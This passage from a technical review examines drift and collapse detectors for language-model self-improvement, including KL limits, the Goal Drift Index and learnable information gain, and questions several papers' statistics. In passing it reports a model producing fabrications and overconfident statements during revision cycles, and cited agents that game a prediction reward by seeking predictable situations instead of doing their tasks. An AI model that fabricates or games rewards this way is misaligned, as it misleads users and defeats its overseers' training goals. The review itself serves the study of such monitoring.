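A looser limit on KL divergence can still catch a model that converges on one answer to every question. If the base model gave an answer with probability p and the trained model always gives it, the KL divergence between their answers to that question is ln(1/p). That is 0.51 for an answer that started at 60%, whether it is right or wrong, and 4.6 for one that started at 1%. This probably helps explain why the KL divergence jumped when Shafayat and colleagues' model began to answer 1 to everything. An average limit of 1 per question would rule out a complete collapse of this kind. But it would also block some legitimate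 learning on hard questions, where the leading answer may start at only 7% and always giving it produces a divergence of 2.7.

In real runs, a trainer has little room for error in setting the limit. He and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 questions, and about twice that with 512. The trainer would have to know in advance where between those two values to set the limit.

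Most trainers subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence, instead of stopping at a limit. The penalties in these experiments were too weak to matter much. Shafayat and colleagues used a β of 0.001, and their model collapsed anyway. Experiments by He and colleagues used 0.005, which delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. The formula for p′ shows why. If the penalty is always measured against the original base model, training can multiply the odds of a leading answer by at most e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% can never pass about 80%. With β = 0.005, the maximum factor is e^200, which is no limit in practice.

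A KL limit can stop a model from answering 1 to everything, but the model can still become certain of a wrong answer that the base model already favored. A penalty strong enough to hold wrong answers at 80% would also hold right answers at 80%. The trainer needs labeled questions to find these confident errors.

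## Drift scores built for self-improvement rounds

Besides majority voting, a language model can improve itself by repeatedly revising its own answers, or by writing both the questions and the answers it trains on. In 2026 researchers proposed drift scores for these kinds of self-improvement rounds. Some flag answers that have moved too far from where they started, and others flag rounds whose data contain too little that is new.

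The Goal Drift Index is of the first type. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) built it in *SAHOO* from measures that resemble those used in production monitoring.

### Four measures in one number

The index compares a model's current answer to a task with its first answer. It has four parts:

- Meaning is (1 − s)/2, where s is the cosine similarity of the two answers' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and s is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.
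- Vocabulary is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of the two answers.
- Structure is the average relative change in features such as length and number of lines, with each change capped at 1.
- Distribution is the Wasserstein distance between the embeddings of baseline and recent answers, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other.

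The index is a weighted sum of the four components, and a value above 0.44 triggers an alarm. Suppose a revised answer reaches the same conclusion but doubles the number of words and lines, leaving a third structural feature unchanged. The other values in this example are invented.

| Part | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.019 |
| Vocabulary | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.036 |
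| Structure | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.140 |
| Distribution | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.087 |

The index is 0.28, and half of it comes from the extra length. Each part's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight, so the weights alone don't support Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that changes in meaning dominate the index. The meaning part would add only 0.19 even for an answer on an unrelated subject (s = 0).

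### Revised answers and few labels

The procedure Sahoo and colleagues describe scores an answer, puts the feedback into an "improvement prompt" and asks for another answer. They call the result of each cycle an improved model, but they describe no weight update. This would count as inference refinement in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), which uses the term for methods that improve outputs without changing the model's parameters. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the index would behave in a loop that retrains the model.

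The procedure isn't label-free either. It scores each answer against a reference solution, and those scores feed into the next prompt.

Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and the threshold using human judgments of whether an answer had drifted substantially. They report six calibration tasks in one place and 18 in another, with three cycles per task. The conference abstract of *SAHOO* also gives 18. With one label per answer, that is 18 or 54 labels, which is very few for setting four weights and a threshold. If ten of those answers had drifted and the threshold caught nine, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 56% to nearly 100%. The labels also don't record whether the drift was harmful.

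The index also needs a noise level for comparison. The model sampled its answers at a temperature of about 0.7, so they would vary even without feedback. Sahoo and colleagues estimated baseline drift during calibration but don't report it. An average index of 0.33 could therefore partly reflect sampling variation.

### Fabrications below the threshold

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, 63 from each of three benchmarks, for up to 20 cycles per task.

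| Domain | Quality, first to last | Relative gain | Average index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 to 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 to 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 to 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

The experiment had no control group that revised its answers without the safeguards, so the gains may come from the feedback alone.

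Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were overconfident statements. The framework found them through a separate constraint check. But the average index was below 0.44 in every domain, including the one with all the violations, so a low average is no evidence that a model has stopped making things up.

The index could still have flagged the fabrications. The standard deviation for truthfulness was 0.118, so if the values were roughly normal, about 23% of them were above the threshold, and the fabrications could have been concentrated there. Sahoo and colleagues don't compare index values for answers with and without violations. The average was 0.02 to 0.03 higher for truthfulness, but with 63 tasks per domain that could easily be chance. The comparison between domains is also uneven, because valid syntax is easier to achieve and check than truth.

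The Goal Drift Index is likely to miss fabrications. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, made two versions of each of 8,327 short texts: a near-copy with one fact or logical relation altered, and a faithful but much longer rewrite. An ordinary embedding model placed the altered copy closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of cases, with average similarities of 0.992 and 0.827. At those averages, the meaning part would add 0.0015 to the index for the altered copy and 0.033 for the rewrite, about 20 times as much. The rewrite's length would also raise the structure part. Sahoo and colleagues used a different embedding, but even after training specifically to notice altered facts, Adeola's model ranked only 29% of cases correctly.

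Detectors of false statements have the same problem. In Sinha (2025), *The Semantic Illusion*, detectors based on semantic similarity that were required to catch about 95% of false answers from real language models also flagged between 50% and 100% of the faithful ones, depending on the benchmark. On one of these benchmarks, a language model judge caught 67% of the false answers and flagged 7% of the faithful ones. Sinha estimates that embedding-based detectors would still flag about 78% of the faithful answers at that catch rate.

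### Conflicting counts and a missing test

Sahoo and colleagues report that 27.5% of tasks converged, meaning that quality had stopped changing. But they give the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5%, the rate they report elsewhere. The 27.5% may be a mistake, although a figure caption also says that 72.5% did not converge.

The number of cycles is also puzzling. A run should stop when it converges or when its index passes 0.44, and the second rule would itself help keep the average index low. With 173 tasks converging after an average of 8.2 cycles, the total should be about 1,700, but the reported total is 3,780. That is exactly 20 cycles for each task, which suggests that no run stopped early.

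The most important gap is that nobody tested whether a high index predicts a later loss of quality. Sahoo and colleagues report that the 16 tasks that failed to converge passed a threshold after 4.5 cycles on average, but they don't say how many of the other 173 also passed it. A task can also fail to converge without getting worse. In their "capability alignment ratio", they divide the gain in quality by the index, so they assume that drift is harmful without testing it.

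The researchers recorded 170 regressions, cases in which quality fell back, so the data for a test should exist. However, 117 of these came from one task. The number of constraint violations is also 170, and both counts average 2.7 per truthfulness task, so the two may have been mixed up.

### Other composite scores

A weighted average can stay high even when one of its parts fails. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines 12 measures of AI agents' behavior into an Agent Stability Index, where 1 means perfect stability and three consecutive windows below 0.75 raise an alarm. One measure, how often a human has to step in, has a weight of about 0.067. If its score fell from 1 to 0 while the others stayed at 1, the index would still be 0.93. Rath set the weights without fitting them to data and tested the index only in simulation.

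*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses a drift score with only two parts, weighted by default at 0.6 for broken rules and 0.4 for changes in the mix of actions. With these weights, a fall of 20 percentage points in compliance adds 0.12 to the score, and so does a harmless change in the mix of actions with a divergence of 0.3. Reporting the two parts separately would distinguish these cases.

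Choosing the threshold takes as much care as choosing the weights. *Recursive Governance* (2026) sets thresholds by repeatedly simulating agents that haven't changed. In one simulation, a badly matched version of this procedure gave a threshold of 0.126 instead of 0.052 and understated one agent's drift. It also flagged three agents that the matched version placed within bounds. This calibration controls false alarms for an agent that should stay the same, but during training we already know that the agent is changing.

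### Measuring what is new in each round

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, take the opposite approach. They propose that self-training should stop when a new round's data add little to the previous round's. In their main setup, one model writes questions and another answers them, with majority votes as pseudo-labels. They call their measure "learnable information gain" and estimate it as follows:

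1. Fine-tune a small language model, Pythia-160M, on the questions and answers from the previous round.
2. Use it to compute the average negative log probability per token of the previous round's text. This is high when the text is hard to predict.
3. Do the same for the new round's text.
4. Subtract the first average from the second. The difference is the gain, C.
5. Raise an alarm when C falls below a tenth of its first-round value, and stop training when it stays there for two rounds.

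If the old text averages 1.2 and the new text 1.5, the gain is 0.3. The small model starts from scratch each round and never uses the main model's weights. It adds about 4% to the computing time when the main model has four billion parameters.

If the small model fitted the old data perfectly, the gain would be

C = KL(new‖old) + H(new) − H(old)

where H is entropy, averaged per token like the KL divergence. The gain therefore rises when the data change and falls when they become less varied, and the two effects can cancel. The table shows this for data with only two possible outcomes.

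| Old round | New round | KL divergence | Change in entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 90/10 | 0.37 | −0.37 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 50/50 | 0.51 | +0.37 | 0.88 |
| 90/10 | 99/1 | 0.07 | −0.27 | −0.20 |

A gain of zero can mean that nothing has changed or that the data have become much narrower. This suits an alarm for collapse, but a model that stops making mistakes also produces narrower data, so the alarm could also stop useful training.

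### How well a low gain forecasts decline

Wang and colleagues tracked the gain in six self-training methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, each for 15 rounds of mathematics training. In every run, accuracy rose and then fell, and the alarm came one to four rounds before the peak. In the simplest loop, the alarm came in round 3, and accuracy peaked at 43% in round 4 and fell to 29% by round 15. That loop checked answers against the correct ones, so wrong majority votes can't explain its decline.

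The alarm also came one round early with a Llama model and on programming problems. When the researchers matched text lengths and standardized formatting, the alarm still came in the same round, so it was not just a response to longer answers.

Using the gain to decide when to stop gave an average accuracy of 46.3% across the six runs, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds. Stopping when accuracy on labeled validation questions peaked gave 47.0%, so the label-free rule achieved most of the improvement that labels did in these runs.

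The evidence that the alarm predicts a decline is weaker. Every run declined, so the experiments can't show how often the alarm would go off falsely. An alarm set to go off in round 3 of every run would also have preceded all six peaks, and Wang and colleagues did not compare their rule with stopping at a fixed round. When they switched a run from mathematics to programming without retraining the small model, the alarm came two rounds after the peak. Their proof that the gain shrinks over time assumes that successive rounds differ less and less, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

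Runs that stay healthy matter because they can reveal false alarms, as with a related warning sign in *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang retrained small language models on their own text and checked whether the entropy of their predictions on a fixed set of examples fell below half its original value. In five runs on children's stories, either this sign or a similar fall in the change between generations always came before visible collapse, typically by two generations. With GPT-2, entropy crossed the threshold in generation 4, and perplexity passed five times its minimum in generation 7. In another GPT-2 run with 10% real text, entropy crossed the threshold in generation 2 but the model never collapsed, which was a false alarm by Zhang's own criterion.

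*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a better test of a warning rule because it measures both missed collapses and false alarms. The study trained AI agents with a reward for predicting what they would observe next, and some collapsed, seeking predictable situations instead of completing their tasks. The rule detected all three collapses held out for testing, 13 to 73 training steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. Both samples are small, and one false alarm in 11 is compatible with a true rate as high as 41%.

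### New text that is false

Information gain measures how unfamiliar text is, not whether it is true. A small language model can't check a competition solution, so a new mistake may raise the gain as much as a new insight. If a model began inventing theorems, the gain would probably rise and delay the alarm. A sudden switch to unrelated words, like the one in Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model, could also raise the gain in the round when it happened.

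Wang and colleagues also multiply each answer's training signal by its gain, or by zero if the gain is negative, which could make such mistakes worse. Suppose the previous round's answers had an average score of 1.2 and the majority votes for a wrong answer. An attempt that reaches that answer by unusual reasoning and scores 1.7 gets a weight of 0.5, while a familiar, correct solution to another question that scores 1.2 gets a weight of zero.

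Once the gain is exhausted, an optional extension can be used to find useful outside data by training one small model on the main model's correct answers and another on its incorrect ones. In the self-training loop, however, an answer counts as correct if it matches the majority vote. If a large majority of the model's attempts give the same wrong answer, the extension treats that answer as already learned.
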